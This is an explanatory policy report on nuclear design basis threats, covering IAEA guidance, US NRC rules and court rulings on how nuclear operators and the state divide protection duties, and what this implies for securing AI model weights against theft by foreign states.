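# Attacks beyond the design basis threat: how nuclear operators and the state share protection, and what that means for AI model weights

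## What is a design basis threat, and what are model weights?

A design basis threat (DBT) is a state's description of the adversaries that the operator of a nuclear site must be able to defeat. It covers how many attackers might come, what they might carry, what they know and who might help them from inside. The operator designs and tests the site's protection against this description, and the state is mainly responsible for dealing with attackers who exceed it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had DBTs in its regulations since 1979, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) offers its member states guidance on writing them. AI developers now have a related problem. A training run that costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars produces model weights, a set of numbers that an intruder can copy, and the most capable intruders work for foreign governments.

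### Theft, sabotage and the race against the clock

Physical protection means the measures that detect, delay and stop theft and sabotage at nuclear sites. Thieves with enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium could try to build a nuclear explosive, and less potent radioactive material can be used in a device that scatters contamination. Saboteurs damage a reactor or its spent fuel so that radiation escapes. Guards can still stop a thief on the way out with the material, whereas a saboteur only has to get in.

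Protection has three functions. Sensors, cameras and patrols detect an intruder, fences, walls and vault doors delay him, and armed guards, or police and soldiers from outside, respond. The order and timing matter because delay helps only once somebody knows that an attack is under way. Suppose an intruder needs six minutes to cut through a steel door and two more to reach a pump and wreck it, while the guards need five minutes from the alarm to get into position. If a sensor on the outside of the door detects him as he starts cutting, the guards have eight minutes and arrive in time. If the sensor is on the inside and detects him only once he is through, they have two minutes and arrive three minutes after the pump is wrecked.

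The guards must do more than arrive. The NRC requires power reactors to detect, assess, interdict and neutralize threats. Someone must judge whether an alarm is real, and the guards must then block the attackers and defeat them. Whether they can do so depends on the attackers' numbers and weapons, so a site needs a description of the attackers before it can decide how many guards to hire or how thick to make a door.

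### Who does what

The operator is the company or public body that holds the licence to run the site (the "licensee" in US rules). The regulator sets the security requirements and checks that operators meet them. In the United States, the NRC does this for civil sites. The wider state, including its intelligence services, police and armed forces, supports both.

The IAEA's 2021 guide, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, describes how a design basis threat (DBT) passes from the state to operators. State agencies pool their intelligence and write a threat assessment, an evaluation of all credible adversaries. A designated authority derives the DBT from this assessment, and the regulator gives the DBT to the operators. Each operator then works out with the regulator how such adversaries might attack its site, including which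 routes they would take, how long each barrier would delay them, and how likely the sensors would be to detect them. The operator designs defences to defeat those attacks and describes them in a security plan, which the regulator evaluates. IAEA guidance is not binding, but most states draw on it.

In a simpler method, the regulator keeps the threat information to itself and prescribes the fences, locks and alarms. The IAEA considers this adequate for less dangerous material, but advises states to consider a DBT for the theft of the most sensitive category of nuclear material and for sabotage that could have severe radiological consequences. A DBT requires more skill from both regulator and operator, but it lets the operator fit the defence to the site and gives everyone a standard to test against.

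In the United States, the NRC has tested security at nuclear power plants since 1991 with mock attacks called "force-on-force" exercises, in which the simulated attackers stay within the DBT. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), the commissioners voted in April 2026 to phase out NRC-led exercises by 2028. Operators will then run the exercises while NRC staff observe.

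### What a DBT contains

The IAEA guide includes a model DBT, in effect a form for the state to fill in, with one column for armed adversaries and another for unarmed ones. The American equivalent is public law. *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* of the Code of Federal Regulations contains separate but nearly identical DBTs for sabotage and theft. The table compares the form with the American text on sabotage.

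| Attribute | What the state enters in the IAEA's model | Public US text on sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | A figure | One or several groups, or individuals, through one or several entry points; no figure |
| Weapons | Automatic or semi-automatic weapons, side arms, knives | Suitable weapons, including hand-held automatic weapons with silencers and long-range accuracy |
| Explosives | Type and quantity | Hand-carried explosives, and vehicle bombs on land or water; no quantity |
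| Skills | Planning diversions, attacking in several small groups, breaching barriers, cutting communications | Military training, and enough knowledge to find the equipment that matters |
| Resolve | Willingness to kill; willingness to die | Both |
| Insider help | Active or passive, violent or non-violent, and the insider's job | Active, passive or both; also an internal threat in its own right |
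| Cyber capability | Software and hardware tools, expertise, persistence, influence over the supply chain | "A cyber attack", without further detail |

Neither column names an organisation. The IAEA has states sort the adversaries in the threat assessment into types and define each type by what it can do, using labels such as "terrorists" or "criminals" only for convenience. The resulting representative adversary should be believable, so the IAEA warns against simply adding together the worst features of every group on file and asks for a combination that could occur in one real adversary. To avoid circular reasoning, it also bars those writing a DBT from dropping an adversary because a site's present defences would defeat it. The operator could later remove those defences on the ground that the DBT did not call for them.

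The blanks in the American column are deliberate, because the numbers and quantities are secret. In its 2007 final rule, the NRC described the public text as "general adversary characteristics" from which operators build defences specific to each site. The IAEA likewise treats any DBT in use as sensitive information. A gang that knew the guards had trained against six attackers could bring ten. But secrecy also prevents residents and outside experts from checking whether the figure is high enough. They must take the word of a regulator and an industry that both know what a higher figure would cost.

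American rules around the DBT are also changing. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal published in June, would keep the DBT and the four duties to detect, assess, interdict and neutralize, but would require operators to provide "reasonable assurance" instead of "high assurance". The commissioners had decided in 2016 that the two terms meant the same in practice. The proposal would also apply the DBT in fewer places. Some spent fuel stores that are separate from a working reactor would no longer have to defend against it. A reactor would be exempt from most of the physical protection rules for power reactors if its operator showed that a DBT attacker could not cause a release above set limits, even with no guards and no action by staff. The final rule is due on 12 January 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking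 Timeline* (2026), last updated on 1 September.

### A design basis without an enemy

Nuclear engineers also use "design basis" in safety, where it has a different meaning. A design basis accident is a failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, that the designers assume will happen and that the plant must survive without releasing too much radiation. The IAEA's *SSG-2 (Rev. 1) Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* places such accidents between ordinary operating disturbances and the more extreme conditions that include severe accidents. Plants also have a design basis for natural hazards, such as an earthquake of a certain strength or a flood of a certain height.

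A natural event can exceed the design basis, as the tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi did in 2011. The engineering firm SGH's *Evaluation of Design Robustness of Nuclear Installations Against External Hazards* (2024) lists the need for spare margin against such hazards among the lessons of the accident. The IAEA's *SSG-68 Design of Nuclear Installations Against External Events Excluding Earthquakes* accordingly recommends that designers also examine events beyond the design basis, to make sure that a slightly bigger flood does not cause a sudden and much bigger failure.

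Unlike floods, human attackers adapt to defences. Engineers can estimate a flood's likely height from past records and publish the estimate without making a flood more likely. Attackers choose the time and the weakest entrance, recruit an insider, and change their plan when they learn about a new fence, so past attacks are a poor guide to the next one. The IAEA cautions that defences built only for known threats may fail against future ones, and suggests reviewing the threat assessment and the DBT about every 12 to 18 months. Responsibility beyond the design basis also differs, because the plant's designers still deal with larger floods, while the state becomes primarily responsible for stronger attackers.

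Nuclear safety and nuclear security developed separately. The IAEA's main standard on reactor design leaves security outside its scope, and the agency did not try to give the two fields a common vocabulary until 2022, in a glossary it issued as an interim edition because some security terms were still unsettled. But both fields deal with the same consequences, since a burst pipe and a bomb can release the same radiation. The NRC now proposes to define the goal of reactor security using dose limits already in its licensing rules.

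### Model weights

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training repeatedly adjusts them until the model performs well on enormous quantities of text and other data, and the final values hold nearly everything the model has learned. The research organisation RAND (2024) uses the term for all the parameters learned in training. The weights of frontier models, which match or exceed the best models of their time, fill files of a terabyte or more. Anyone with these files and enough computing power can run the model.

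Model weights are worth stealing because training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models, against less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens, or about 750 words, once a model exists. A thief skips the data collection, the research and the training run. The only other thing the thief needs is the model's architecture, its structure before training, which many employees know and an expert might infer from the weights.

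A foreign state has reasons beyond money to steal model weights. It could close a technological gap with a rival in the time it takes to transfer a file. It could also use the model without being monitored. A developer that sells access through its own servers can refuse requests, look for signs of misuse and close accounts, but it has none of these controls over a copy on someone else's machines. A government that wanted help with cyber attacks or weapons research would value that privacy, and it could retrain the model to stop refusing.

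The owner also cannot count on recovering stolen weights. Stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the inventory, and police who find it can return it. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. Even if investigators find a copy and wipe it, they cannot show that no other copy exists, especially inside a foreign intelligence service. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. Protecting weights therefore depends more on preventing theft than protecting nuclear material does.

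The means of attack differ as well. The IAEA considers a cyber attack alone very unlikely to be enough to remove nuclear material, because somebody still has to carry it out of the building. Hackers would more likely disable the alarms or forge a pass for armed accomplices. Model weights, however, may be stolen entirely over a network connection. Fences and armed guards, which are traditionally central to nuclear protection, therefore matter less for weights than control of computers and of the people allowed to use them.

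Even so, the developer and the nuclear operator both have limited budgets and legal powers, and both hold something that a far stronger adversary may want. Both therefore face the question of who must stop an attacker too strong for them. RAND observed that discussions of commercial security often leave out top-priority operations by states, and it put such operations at the upper end of its five-level scale for protecting weights. Its recommendations were for developers, and the study did not cover what governments might do. The nuclear field has had to write down an answer, because a DBT covers attackers only up to a certain strength, and stronger ones still exist.

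## How does international guidance divide the duty between operator and state?

The main treaty on protecting civil nuclear sites is the 1979 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. It originally dealt mostly with material in international transport. In 2005 its parties adopted the IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, which took effect in 2016 and extended the treaty to nuclear sites and to material in domestic use and storage. The amendment contains twelve "fundamental principles", lettered A to L.

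Under Principle A, responsibility for a country's system of physical protection "rests entirely with that State". Under Principle E, the state should ensure that licence holders have the "prime responsibility" for implementing protection. The principles are compatible if the state answers for the whole system and each operator answers for the work at its own site, which is the view the IAEA took in guidance from 2018. A state meets its responsibility by passing laws, appointing a regulator and giving operators the primary responsibility for protecting their sites. It also sets the standard that protection must reach, because it has to accept the residual risk if protection fails.

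The operator's share of responsibility depends on how the state regulates. If the regulator prescribes the fences and alarms instead of issuing a DBT, the operator only has to keep them in working order, and the IAEA places the prime responsibility for addressing the risk on the state.

Under Principle G, a state should base physical protection on its own "current evaluation of the threat". The treaty assigns responsibility for protection, but it does not mention a DBT or any limit on the attackers an operator must face. It also requires parties to apply the principles only "insofar as is reasonable and practicable".

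States have to look to the IAEA's non-binding guidance for the line between the operator's duty and their own. The DBT entered the agency's recommendations in 1999, according to *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document*, a history by Australia's foreign ministry. The 2011 edition of the recommendations, INFCIRC/225/Revision 5, recommends that states record clear lines of responsibility, especially where the armed responders do not work for the operator. In 2009 the IAEA published a more detailed guide on how to draw those lines, which it replaced in 2021.

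### Three bands in 2009

Two diagrams in the IAEA's *Development, Use and Maintenance of the Design Basis Threat* (2009) rank threats from low capability at the bottom to high at the top. Two horizontal lines cross the scale. The lower line is the DBT, and the upper is the "maximum threat capabilities against which protection will be reasonably ensured", or the protection ceiling for short.

The operator has primary responsibility for protection against threats up to the DBT, and the state has it for threats between the DBT and the ceiling. They share the work in both ranges, so police may help against attackers within the DBT, and the operator may help the state stop stronger ones or limit the damage. Nobody develops or assigns protection against threats above the ceiling, so the site has only "some inherent protection" from measures that exist for other reasons. For example, a thick concrete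 wall designed to contain radiation might also withstand a shell.

The DBT could equal the ceiling but not exceed it. If the two were equal, the operator would lead against every attacker that anyone had planned for, leaving no band of threats for the state to lead against. The guide left this choice to each state.

The procedure produced the DBT and a list of threats outside it. The state still required protection against the listed threats and would be the main party countering them. A government that followed the guide would therefore have had a record of the threats it had taken on and of the point beyond which no one planned.

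### One threshold in 2021

In the 2021 revision of its guide, the IAEA removed the explicit ceiling. It tells the state to determine a single level of capability above which the state is responsible for the response, because the operator's capabilities or resources might be insufficient. DBTs should describe adversaries below this level. Responsibility for countering stronger adversaries rests "primarily with the State", with no upper limit. The IAEA also removed both diagrams and the phrase about maximum threat capabilities.

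Under the 2009 guidance, inherent protection was all that a site had against threats above the ceiling. The 2021 text still recognises it, but the state's contingency plan has to include threats beyond the DBT even if the operator's defences offer some inherent protection against them. The state also has to coordinate its response with the operator's plan. A government can no longer cite the guidance as a reason to leave a credible threat out of its planning.

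The practical effect of this change is less clear. The IAEA's stated reasons for the revision include consistency with its later publications and better treatment of cyber attacks, but not removing the ceiling. No government has unlimited troops, and under the 2021 text states should still balance cost and operational impact when they set the threshold. A contingency plan may also have little substance. States presumably still stop preparing at some level of threat. The revision widened their duty on paper, but it also removed the step in which they had to set that level explicitly.

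### From threat assessment to DBT

The 2021 guide divides the derivation of a DBT into five tasks: screening, collating, adjusting for policy, tailoring and finalising.

Officials first identify the targets where a malicious act could have radiological consequences that the state considers unacceptable, and then screen the adversaries in the threat assessment. They may exclude an adversary that lacks the capability to cause such consequences. They may also exclude one that has the capability but neither motive nor intention, though the IAEA urges caution because intelligence about motives can be poor. They record their reasons and reconsider the exclusion if new information arrives.

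The IAEA's rule against counting a site's existing defences, which it calls "a deliberately conservative assumption", applies at this stage. Suppose a row of concrete blocks protects a reactor from truck bombs, and officials leave truck bombers out of the DBT because the blocks would stop them. If the operator later wants to remove the blocks to widen the road, the regulator has no basis in the DBT for refusing.

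Next, officials group the remaining adversaries into types. One reason not to simply combine the worst traits on file, the IAEA wrote in 2009, is that some may be incompatible. Forty attackers with heavy weapons, for instance, could hardly also rely on stealth.

The steps so far rely mostly on evidence, but officials then adjust the result for policy reasons. They may raise the assumed capabilities to allow for gaps in intelligence or to keep the DBT valid as threats grow, or lower them after weighing costs and benefits. Officials can compare a site's benefit to society with the harm an attack could do and the cost of preventing it, and can look at how the country protects chemical plants or explosives stores that could cause similar harm. They may also consider public confidence, the confidence of neighbouring states, and the division of duties between operator and state.

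The IAEA expects cost to push the DBT down and the other policy factors to push it up. It is doubtful that the division of duties pushes it up, because a state that decides its army will deal with anyone carrying anti-tank missiles takes those missiles out of the DBT. The 2009 guide also warned that concern about costs should not lead to "an understatement of the threat", but the 2021 text omits this warning. An operator who reads only the DBT therefore cannot tell whether it leaves out anti-tank missiles because no credible adversary has them, because stopping them would cost too much, or because the army has accepted the job.

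Officials then tailor the description to particular sites. A plant on a coast may need to consider attackers in boats, and one near a border may face a group that is absent elsewhere. In 2009 the procedure had three phases, and tailoring was not a separate step.

The responsible authority considers comments from other agencies and affected parties before finalising the DBT, but makes the decision itself. The 2009 guide went further and called for the authority to gain the consent of all relevant state organisations. Consent matters most for the police and the armed forces, because they are responsible for whatever threats the DBT leaves out.

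### Four invented adversaries

A hypothetical country has one nuclear power station. The station's guards are allowed to carry rifles but nothing heavier, and the nearest army unit is 40 minutes away by road. The threat assessment lists four adversaries, each with some motive and the ability to cause a serious release of radiation. The government sets the design basis threat (DBT) just above the six-person cell and, under the 2009 guide, the ceiling just above the former soldiers.

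| Invented adversary | 2009 guide | 2021 guide |
|---|---|---|
| A dismissed electrician with hand tools and a friend on the staff | Within the DBT: operator leads | Below the threshold: operator leads |
| A cell of six with automatic rifles, hand-carried explosives and a bribed guard | Within the DBT: operator leads | Below the threshold: operator leads |
| Twenty-five former soldiers with heavy machine guns and anti-tank missiles, arriving by helicopter | Between the DBT and the ceiling: state leads | Above the threshold: state leads |
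| A rebel army of 400 with artillery, based across the border | Above the ceiling: inherent protection only | Above the threshold: state leads |

The operator must have defences that would defeat the electrician and the cell, and the regulator can test them. The government has to prepare for the former soldiers, perhaps by watching for such groups and keeping an airborne unit on call. The operator's staff can still help by raising the alarm, locking the inner doors and shutting down the reactor while they wait for the government's forces.

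The rebel army is the only adversary that the two guides treat differently. Under the 2009 guide, the government could record that it had no specific plan and would rely on thick walls. Under the 2021 guide, it has to consider the rebels in its contingency plan, though that plan may only be to move troops to the border when intelligence officers give a warning.

Now suppose parliament allows the guards to carry heavy machine guns and the operator hires fifty more guards. The government could then move the former soldiers into the DBT because the guard force is stronger, even though the soldiers are exactly as dangerous as before.

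### A circular definition

The line thus depends partly on operators' capabilities, and it then determines their obligations. In 2009 the IAEA wrote that an operator's duties should match its "missions, capabilities, resources, and authority". The 2021 threshold similarly refers to the point at which an operator's capabilities might not suffice. An operator with few guards could therefore receive an undemanding DBT, pass its tests, and have no regulatory reason to hire more.

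The IAEA wants the regulator to hear from operators about the financial, operational and safety effects of a proposed DBT, and accepts that their knowledge may influence how responsibility is divided. Operators are often the only people who know how a new fence would affect the running of the plant, but they also have an interest in describing it as expensive.

The guidance partly protects against this. Officials write the threat assessment before they consider what an operator can manage, and a state authority makes the final decision. Under Principle D of the convention, that authority should be independent of bodies that promote nuclear energy. If a state needs the level of assurance that a DBT provides but the operator or regulator lacks the means to use one, the IAEA tells the state to make the resources and skills available.

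The circularity is also less of a problem for some limits than for others. A private company cannot tap telephones or shoot down aircraft, however much it spends, so the state has good reason to take on an adversary who can only be stopped in those ways. A shortage of guards is a weaker reason, because the operator could hire more. The question is then whether the extra protection is worth its price and who should pay, and officials should say so. American regulators have described the limit as what one can reasonably expect of a private guard force, which could cover both kinds of limit.

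The 2009 ceiling also acted as a check on lowering the DBT. If a government lowered the DBT but left the ceiling where it was, every adversary that the operator no longer had to face moved onto the state's list. The 2021 guide also passes these adversaries to the state, but it does not call for a separate list of those against which protection must be reasonably assured. This makes it easier for a government to remove an adversary from the operator's duty without anyone else preparing for it.

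Transferring responsibility to the state may weaken protection in practice, even when the transfer is clear. In a 2017 conference paper, *Protecting Nuclear Materials and Facilities Against the Full Spectrum of Plausible Threats*, the Harvard researchers Bunn, Roth and Tobey observed that American operators undergo inspections and mock attacks, while the state's ability to handle threats beyond the DBT is "rarely if ever subject to exercises and tests". Lowering the DBT can therefore leave some adversaries to state organisations that do not have to demonstrate they can stop them.

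### Should there be a common minimum?

Because each state evaluates its own threats, two countries with the same quantity of plutonium can require very different protection. Bunn and colleagues argued that no country is safe enough to go below a common baseline. They proposed that every state protect weapons-usable material and major nuclear facilities against a well-placed insider, a modest group of well-armed, well-trained outsiders who can split into more than one team, and both working together. The baseline would also include cyber attacks that disable or confuse the security system.

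Their main example is a 2009 robbery in which a gang with automatic weapons landed a helicopter on the roof of a cash depot in Västberga, Sweden. The robbers smashed through a skylight, climbed down ladders, blew open the vault and flew away with the money. They had scattered metal spikes on the surrounding roads to delay police cars and left a fake bomb at the police heliport. Sweden was not considered especially dangerous, and much of the gang had come from Serbia.

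The robbery shows that a capable group can travel to a quiet country, defeat a guarded building and delay the kind of outside response on which many nuclear sites rely. A single robbery cannot show how likely an attack on a reactor is, and people who steal cash may have no use for plutonium. Bunn and colleagues also reported that nuclear security experts in several countries with weapons-usable material had dismissed as implausible some tactics that criminals had already used elsewhere. If so, some national evaluations are themselves flawed, and telling states to follow their own evaluations will not fix the problem.

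The treaty lends support to the reply from state sovereignty. Principle G refers to the state's own evaluation of the threat, and the IAEA text preserves a state's sovereign rights apart from the commitments it has expressly made. It also allows a state to withhold information whose disclosure would endanger its security. There are also practical reasons to defer to the state. A government has its own intelligence, knows what its police and army can do, and pays for much of the protection. It may object to buying defences against attackers it has good reason to think are absent when it could spend the money on a threat it does face.

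Bunn and colleagues accept much of this. They want each state to assess its own threats and call the baseline "a floor, not a ceiling", since a security system adequate in Canada might be far too weak in Pakistan. The disagreement is over whether a state may conclude that the threat it faces is below that baseline. The case for allowing this is weakest for theft, because thieves can take plutonium from a lightly guarded site and use it in another country, whose citizens had no say in the site's security.

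A common minimum could also change how the operator and the state divide the duty. The principles that Bunn and colleagues propose would commit governments to require "facility operators and transporters" to protect against every capability that national security agencies judge plausible, including at least the baseline. This would require more of operators than the IAEA does, because the agency expects some credible adversaries to fall outside the DBT. In the invented country, the operator might have to defend against the former soldiers too. Governments could agree on a minimum threat and still each choose whether guards, police or soldiers defend against it, which would be easier to reconcile with sovereignty.

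Secrecy is another obstacle, since attackers might plan to exceed a published baseline. Bunn and colleagues answer that the baseline would be in general terms and that many states would exceed it by unknown amounts. They add that attackers with an insider's help would know the site's defences anyway. They do not expect a treaty, because governments took so long to negotiate the 2005 amendment and bring it into force. They suggest that a few willing states, beginning with those that hold large stocks of weapons-usable material, make a political commitment that others could join later.

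Bunn, Holgate and colleagues made a milder proposal in *IAEA Nuclear Security Recommendations (INFCIRC/225)*. The IAEA would recommend that every DBT or threat assessment include the capabilities adversaries have demonstrated in the country or nearby countries, and plausible ones not yet demonstrated. Governments should find a requirement tied to regional experience easier to accept. But the Västberga gang came from the other end of Europe, so a Swedish official who looked only at nearby incidents could have missed it. Each state would also again judge for itself what counts as plausible.

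The IAEA can take up these ideas in a new edition of its recommendations. Technical experts from member states began meeting on it in early 2025, according to *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS 21* (2025), a paper for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). NTI's *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026) calls for specific roles and responsibilities and for consistency on essential elements, but would leave states free to choose methods suited to their own threats. The IAEA produces its guidance by consensus, so governments that oppose a common minimum have a good chance of keeping it out.

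## How did the United States decide what private guards must be able to stop?

American regulators first limited what private guards must be able to stop according to who the attacker was. Forty years later, they added a limit based on what a private guard force could reasonably stop. They never repealed the older rule, and the courts have upheld both.

### Missiles from Cuba

In 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, issued a short regulation in response to fears that Cuba might attack nuclear power plants in Florida. The regulation, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), is still in force. It exempts applicants for a reactor licence from providing "design features or other measures for the specific purpose of protection" against attacks or sabotage by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". The NRC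 and the courts call this the "enemy of the state" rule.

Opponents challenged the Commission's position in the federal appeals court in Washington and lost, in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968). The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Commission to license only plants that would give the public "adequate protection" and accord with "the common defense and security". The judges found that Congress had used these phrases to cover concerns such as accidents, foreign control of the licence holder and the safeguarding of nuclear material, and they found no instruction to consider an enemy attack. Hall (2009) recounted the decision in *Public Citizen v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, when another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, ruled on the DBT.

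They also accepted the Commission's argument that it was "simply not practicable" to design reactors against every modern weapon, so the real safeguard had to be the country's defence and internal security forces. The whole nation shared the risk of an enemy attack on a reactor.

This reasoning rested on two claims, that the attacker was an enemy of the United States and that a private company had no practical way to stop him. Both were true of a missile attack from Cuba. But the regulation mentions only the attacker's identity, so it also covers a foreign agent with bolt cutters, whom a private company might be able to stop.

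### Truck bombs

On its own initiative, the NRC began requiring defences against human attackers. Hall counts a February 1977 regulation as the first DBT rule, two years earlier than other accounts do. The regulation covered sabotage by individuals or groups who had hand-held weapons and might have inside information, and the NRC promised to keep the threat under review.

In 1994 the NRC added a four-wheel-drive vehicle to the design basis threat, which attackers could use to transport themselves and their equipment or as a bomb. It acted after an intrusion at a nuclear power plant, the 1993 vehicle bombing of the World Trade Center, and intelligence that extremists could organise such attacks. It required power plants to install vehicle barriers. The industry objected that the 1967 rule shielded it from such demands. The NRC replied that there was "a significant difference in the practicality"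 of stopping a missile and building a barrier. It interpreted the 1967 rule as relieving operators only of measures that were the job of the national defence establishment, so operators were no longer exempt from guarding against an attack just because the attackers might be enemies of the United States.

The 1994 rule also shows that whether the NRC may consider a measure's cost depends on how it classifies the measure. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), the appeals court in Washington held that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides how much protection is adequate. Adequate protection can still leave some risk, and if the NRC wants to require more, it may weigh the cost of the additional measures against their benefits. It classified the defences against truck bombs as additional measures, called them a "matter of prudence" and carried out a cost-benefit analysis.

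### The rule after September 11

After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC issued emergency orders in February 2002 and in January and April 2003 without waiting for a new rule. It kept their details secret. The April 2003 orders enlarged the DBT. Operators had to strengthen their guard forces, add patrols and barriers, check vehicles farther from the plant, screen employees more thoroughly and coordinate more closely with police and the military.

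In July 2004 the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a citizens' group, petitioned the NRC to strengthen the DBT to match the September 11 attacks, with a margin of safety. It also asked for "beamhenges", shields of steel beams and cables around a plant that would break up an incoming airliner. In 2005 Congress ordered the NRC to revise the DBT by rulemaking and to consider twelve factors, including large coordinated teams, suicide attacks, help from several employees, and threats from the air and water.

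The result was the NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007). It assumed more flexible attackers, who could come in one group or several and through one entrance or many. It also added boats, bombs carried by boats, and truck bombs coordinated with an armed assault, and it no longer limited insider help to one person. The NRC said it was redefining adequate protection, whereas it had presented its 1994 changes as additions to adequate protection.

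The most concrete dispute was over the number of attackers. Some commenters wanted guards to be prepared for a force comparable to the 19 hijackers of September 11, and others wanted them to be prepared for up to two dozen attackers. The NRC replied that an official government report had counted "four separate but coordinated" hijackings, which would mean about five attackers each. It acknowledged that the FBI had counted a single act by four teams. The NRC based its own figure, which is secret, partly on a statistical analysis of group sizes in hundreds of terrorist attacks. It said it had included the rare large attacks, but it did not publish how much weight it gave them. The weighting matters because a figure that fits most past attacks could still be far below the largest.

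### What one can reasonably expect of a guard force

The NRC explained the test behind the 2007 rule in its replies to comments. The DBT describes the attackers "against which a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend". The NRC also called the DBT the largest adversary that met this description, so an operator is supposed to provide all the defense that can reasonably be expected of a private force.

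The NRC's clearest argument was that it would be unreasonable for the design basis threat to include an attacker whom operators could defeat only with weapons their guards could not have. Guards generally have access only to weapons that civilians may own. Congress had just allowed the NRC to authorise more powerful ones, but the law still reserved the most powerful weapons and defensive systems for the military and police. This argument does not determine how many attackers with rifles a site must withstand. The NRC relied on its threat assessments and 30 years of experience to decide that, and it rejected detailed criteria because they would limit its judgment.

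Commenters complained that the test left unclear where operators' responsibility ended and the government's began. Several asked for a clear boundary, and some concluded that the government should take over the guarding. The NRC answered that such a boundary was "neither possible nor desirable". It preferred to have operators, police and federal agencies combine their efforts against the widest possible range of attacks. Operators did not have to plan for attackers beyond the DBT, but the NRC still expected their guards to fight such attackers, with "a graded reduction in effectiveness".

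This makes some sense, because guards in the middle of an attack should not have to count the attackers to find out whether they are still responsible. But the DBT already sets where the operator's duty to plan ends. The NRC declined to set where somebody else's duty to plan begins, which the IAEA tells states to do in its 2021 guide. An operator in the United States can therefore know exactly which attackers it must prepare for even if nobody has agreed to prepare for slightly stronger ones.

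The NRC keeps the DBT's secret details in "adversary characteristics documents". Because it treats these as guidance, it can revise them without a new rule as long as it stays within the scope of the public text. Some commenters called this secret rulemaking, while the industry wanted the documents incorporated into the rule so that the NRC could not change the details without consultation. The NRC refused, partly because incorporating them might have exposed them to public disclosure. It had shown drafts to the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute and to the states of New Jersey and Illinois, which had the necessary clearances, but it said it had considered no private comments on the rule.

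### Capability instead of identity

The test also changed the significance of the 1967 rule. Some commenters asked why al-Qaeda was not an enemy of the state, since it seemed to fit the NRC's own 1994 description of such enemies. Industry representatives argued that any stronger DBT would conflict with the 1967 rule. The NRC answered that the DBT sets out what attackers can do and does not focus on their "identity, sponsorship, or nationality." An attacker with greater capabilities is "beyond-DBT" whether or not he is an enemy of the state, and the NRC insisted that the two terms are not equivalent.

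Whether an operator must be able to stop attackers depends on their capabilities, not on who sent them. Three agents of a hostile government, armed with rifles and explosives they can carry on their backs, are enemies of the United States, but their capabilities may fall within the design basis threat (DBT). If they do, the operator must have defences that would defeat them. A domestic militia with artillery has no foreign sponsor but is well beyond the DBT. If responsibility depended on identity, guards would need to know who had sent an intruder before they knew whether they were responsible for stopping him.

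According to the NRC, the 1967 rule was mainly meant to make clear that private companies were not responsible for defending against attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out. The rule still serves that purpose, but the NRC can raise the DBT if private guards gain better means of defence.

The NRC added cyber attack to the text of the DBT in 2007, after a commenter urged it to assess the vulnerability of plant computers. It had already ordered operators to address the problem. A test based on capability has an advantage for cyber attacks, because an operator may never learn who broke into its network. But the argument from weapons is of little help, because one cannot infer from a law that keeps anti-aircraft missiles out of private hands how skilled a hacker an operator should be able to stop.

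In June 2026, the NRC published a security proposal that describes the DBT in a way that is hard to reconcile with the agency's 2007 position. The proposal cites the DBT's "focus on threats posed by non-state actors" to justify looser controls on how operators store and transmit sensitive security information. This passing remark does not amend any rule, and the proposal's list of major changes does not include a change to the 1967 rule. A DBT based on past terrorist attacks could also resemble terrorists without excluding other attackers. Still, an operator could cite the remark to argue that a government's hackers are not its responsibility.

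### Does the test hide a limit on cost?

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, challenged the 2007 rule in the Ninth Circuit with San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace and the State of New York, and California supported them. The challengers argued that the test was new, that it failed to guarantee adequate protection, and that it covertly took cost into account. They said that if the NRC limited the size of the attacking force because a private guard force could reasonably be only so large, the real reason must be the cost of more guards.

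The NRC had already denied this when it issued the rule, and the court accepted the denial. Hall, writing for the majority, found that the test rested on practicality, feasibility and the proper division of defence. An operator might have trouble accommodating a private "standing army" for reasons other than money. The court also saw the test as consistent with earlier policy. In 1977 and 1994 the NRC had asked whether a threat was credible and whether private forces could deal with it, though it had never set this out in one place.

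The answer about a standing army deals only with the extreme case. A site with 20 guards could presumably find room for 30, and the most likely objection to the extra ten is their wages. The NRC said that cost did not determine the DBT, but that it might consider the relative costs of different methods when it worked out the details of compliance in its secret documents and guidance. Outsiders cannot check how much this affects what operators have to do. None of this proves that the NRC lowered the number of attackers to save money. But the court had to decide only whether the agency had acted arbitrarily or unlawfully, not whether it had chosen the right number, and that standard gives an expert agency a lot of room.

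Hall's second answer was that the NRC could legally have considered the cost of making operators defend against aircraft. The NRC had found that the work of other federal agencies and measures to limit damage already gave the public adequate protection from air attack, so any such duty would have gone beyond adequate protection. The more protection the NRC attributes to the state, the less it needs from operators to call the total adequate, and the more of the remaining measures it may reject as too expensive. Cost can therefore affect the operator's duty even if nobody considers it when defining adequate protection.

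### Aircraft

About 820 of the 919 comments on the DBT rule asked for barriers against aircraft, such as "beamhenges" made of steel beams and cables. The NRC agreed that air attack was a serious threat but left it out of the DBT. Shooting down an aircraft would require military weapons such as ground-based missiles. Someone would have to confirm within minutes that an approaching aircraft was hostile and obtain permission to fire, and a missile could harm people living nearby. The NRC considered this a job for the Department of Defense and other federal agencies, which already screened passengers, put air marshals on flights, reinforced cockpit doors and patrolled the skies.

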